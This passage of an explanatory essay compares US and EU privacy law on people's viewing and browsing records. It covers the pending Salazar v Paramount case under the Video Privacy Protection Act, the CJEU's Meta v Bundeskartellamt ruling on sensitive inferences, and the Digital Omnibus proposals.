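The Supreme Court is now considering whom the Act protects online. Michael Salazar subscribed to a free newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news website owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He claims that Paramount gave his viewing history to Facebook without his consent, and wants $2,500 in damages for himself and for each person in the same position. Two appeals courts have ruled that the Act protects anyone who buys, rents or subscribes to anything from a video provider. Two others have ruled that it covers only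 people who obtain audiovisual goods or services, which would probably exclude someone who subscribed only to a newsletter.

At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that the company could ask for consent or stop selling people's information. Paramount argued that Salazar was trying to turn a law about video shops into a ban on targeted advertising. After the hearing, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court would probably side with Salazar, perhaps with limits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* instead emphasised that several justices worried about a flood of lawsuits. The Court appears not to have ruled by early December.

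The Act protects the record from disclosure, but even a complete victory for Salazar wouldn't stop a company from drawing conclusions about its own customers. A streaming service could infer from Ruth's viewing that she despises the rich, and use that to choose what to show her next, without telling anyone else what she had watched.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law goes further and covers some inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists sensitive subjects, including political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Under Article 9, quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), companies may not process personal data "revealing" these things unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

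The Court of Justice of the EU considered browsing records in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute between Facebook's owner and the German competition authority. Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, partly through cookies and embedded buttons, and linked the data to their accounts. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* lists gay dating sites and political parties' websites among the sites that concerned the Court.

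The Court ruled that collecting and linking such visits counts as processing sensitive data if it allows sensitive information to be revealed. According to Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*, it doesn't matter what the company wanted the data for or whether the information is accurate. A journalist who visits a political party's website to check a date therefore has the same protection as a party member, and Meta couldn't avoid the rule by pointing out that many visitors are only curious.

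The GDPR makes an exception for information that people have "manifestly" made public. The Court held that visiting a website doesn't make information public in this sense. According to the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), even clicking "Like" or "Share" does so only if the person has explicitly chosen beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see the information. This is close to the claim that reading isn't a declaration. The Court also said that a company as dominant as Meta can still obtain valid consent. But it held that the company's dominance is an important reason to doubt whether people consented freely, and that the company has to prove they did.

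Suppose Ruth lived in Ireland. A bare record of her visits to her local newspaper's site might not count as sensitive, because it isn't a political site. But if a program concluded from the articles she read that she opposed the government's asylum policy, it would have inferred a political opinion. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the current rules protect opinions inferred from browsing history.

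It is hard to decide which data can "reveal" something sensitive when AI can make almost anything relevant, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law. Kalimeri and colleagues found that a supermarket's app helps predict conformity, so a very broad reading of the rule could make a shopping list sensitive.

### A limit that the Commission dropped

In 2025, the European Commission considered narrowing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data laws. A leaked draft would have given the extra protection only to data that "directly reveals" something sensitive about a particular person. The draft, as quoted by PYMNTS, excluded information that someone could obtain only through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". Digital Watch concluded that the draft would still have protected a statement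 like "I am Muslim" but not a pattern of visits to a political website.

This limit would have removed most of the protection for reading records, because people seldom state their beliefs by opening a page. But the Commission deleted it before publishing the proposal on 19 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, who chairs the group of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

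The rest of the proposal could still affect secondary use. The GDPR now requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists this rule and the one on automated decisions among those the proposal would amend. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that a broader definition of scientific research could let companies reuse data to develop commercial AI. It also argues that new exceptions would weaken protection for inferred sensitive data, because some of it could stay in AI systems when removing it would take disproportionate effort.

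The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), they want to keep the current definition of personal data but would allow companies to use sensitive data to train AI models under certain safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. A month later, a coalition that included the French human rights organisation LDH was still urging legislators not to weaken people's rights (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The 2023 ruling continues to apply until both institutions agree on a text.

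### The record, the inference and the use

The American and European rules protect different things. The table applies them to four things a company might do with Ruth's viewing history.

| What the company does | Video Privacy Protection Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the history to an advertiser under her name | Generally needs her consent | Needs a legal basis, and normally explicit consent if the history reveals something sensitive |
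| Infers her political opinions and keeps them to itself | Doesn't apply | Normally needs her explicit consent |
| Infers that she values security | Doesn't apply | Must follow the ordinary rules on personal data |
| Lets a program make an important decision about her from the profile | Doesn't apply | Restricts decisions made without human involvement |

The third row matters most for value profiles. Schwartz's ten values aren't on the GDPR's list of sensitive subjects. A profile that records Ruth's opposition to asylum hotels has the strongest protection, because it reveals a political opinion. One that lists security among her values may not have it, unless the description also reveals her politics or religion. Under the ordinary rules, she could still ask to see the profile and have mistakes corrected, but the company wouldn't necessarily need her explicit consent to create it. An assistant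 could use either profile to write much the same letter to the council.
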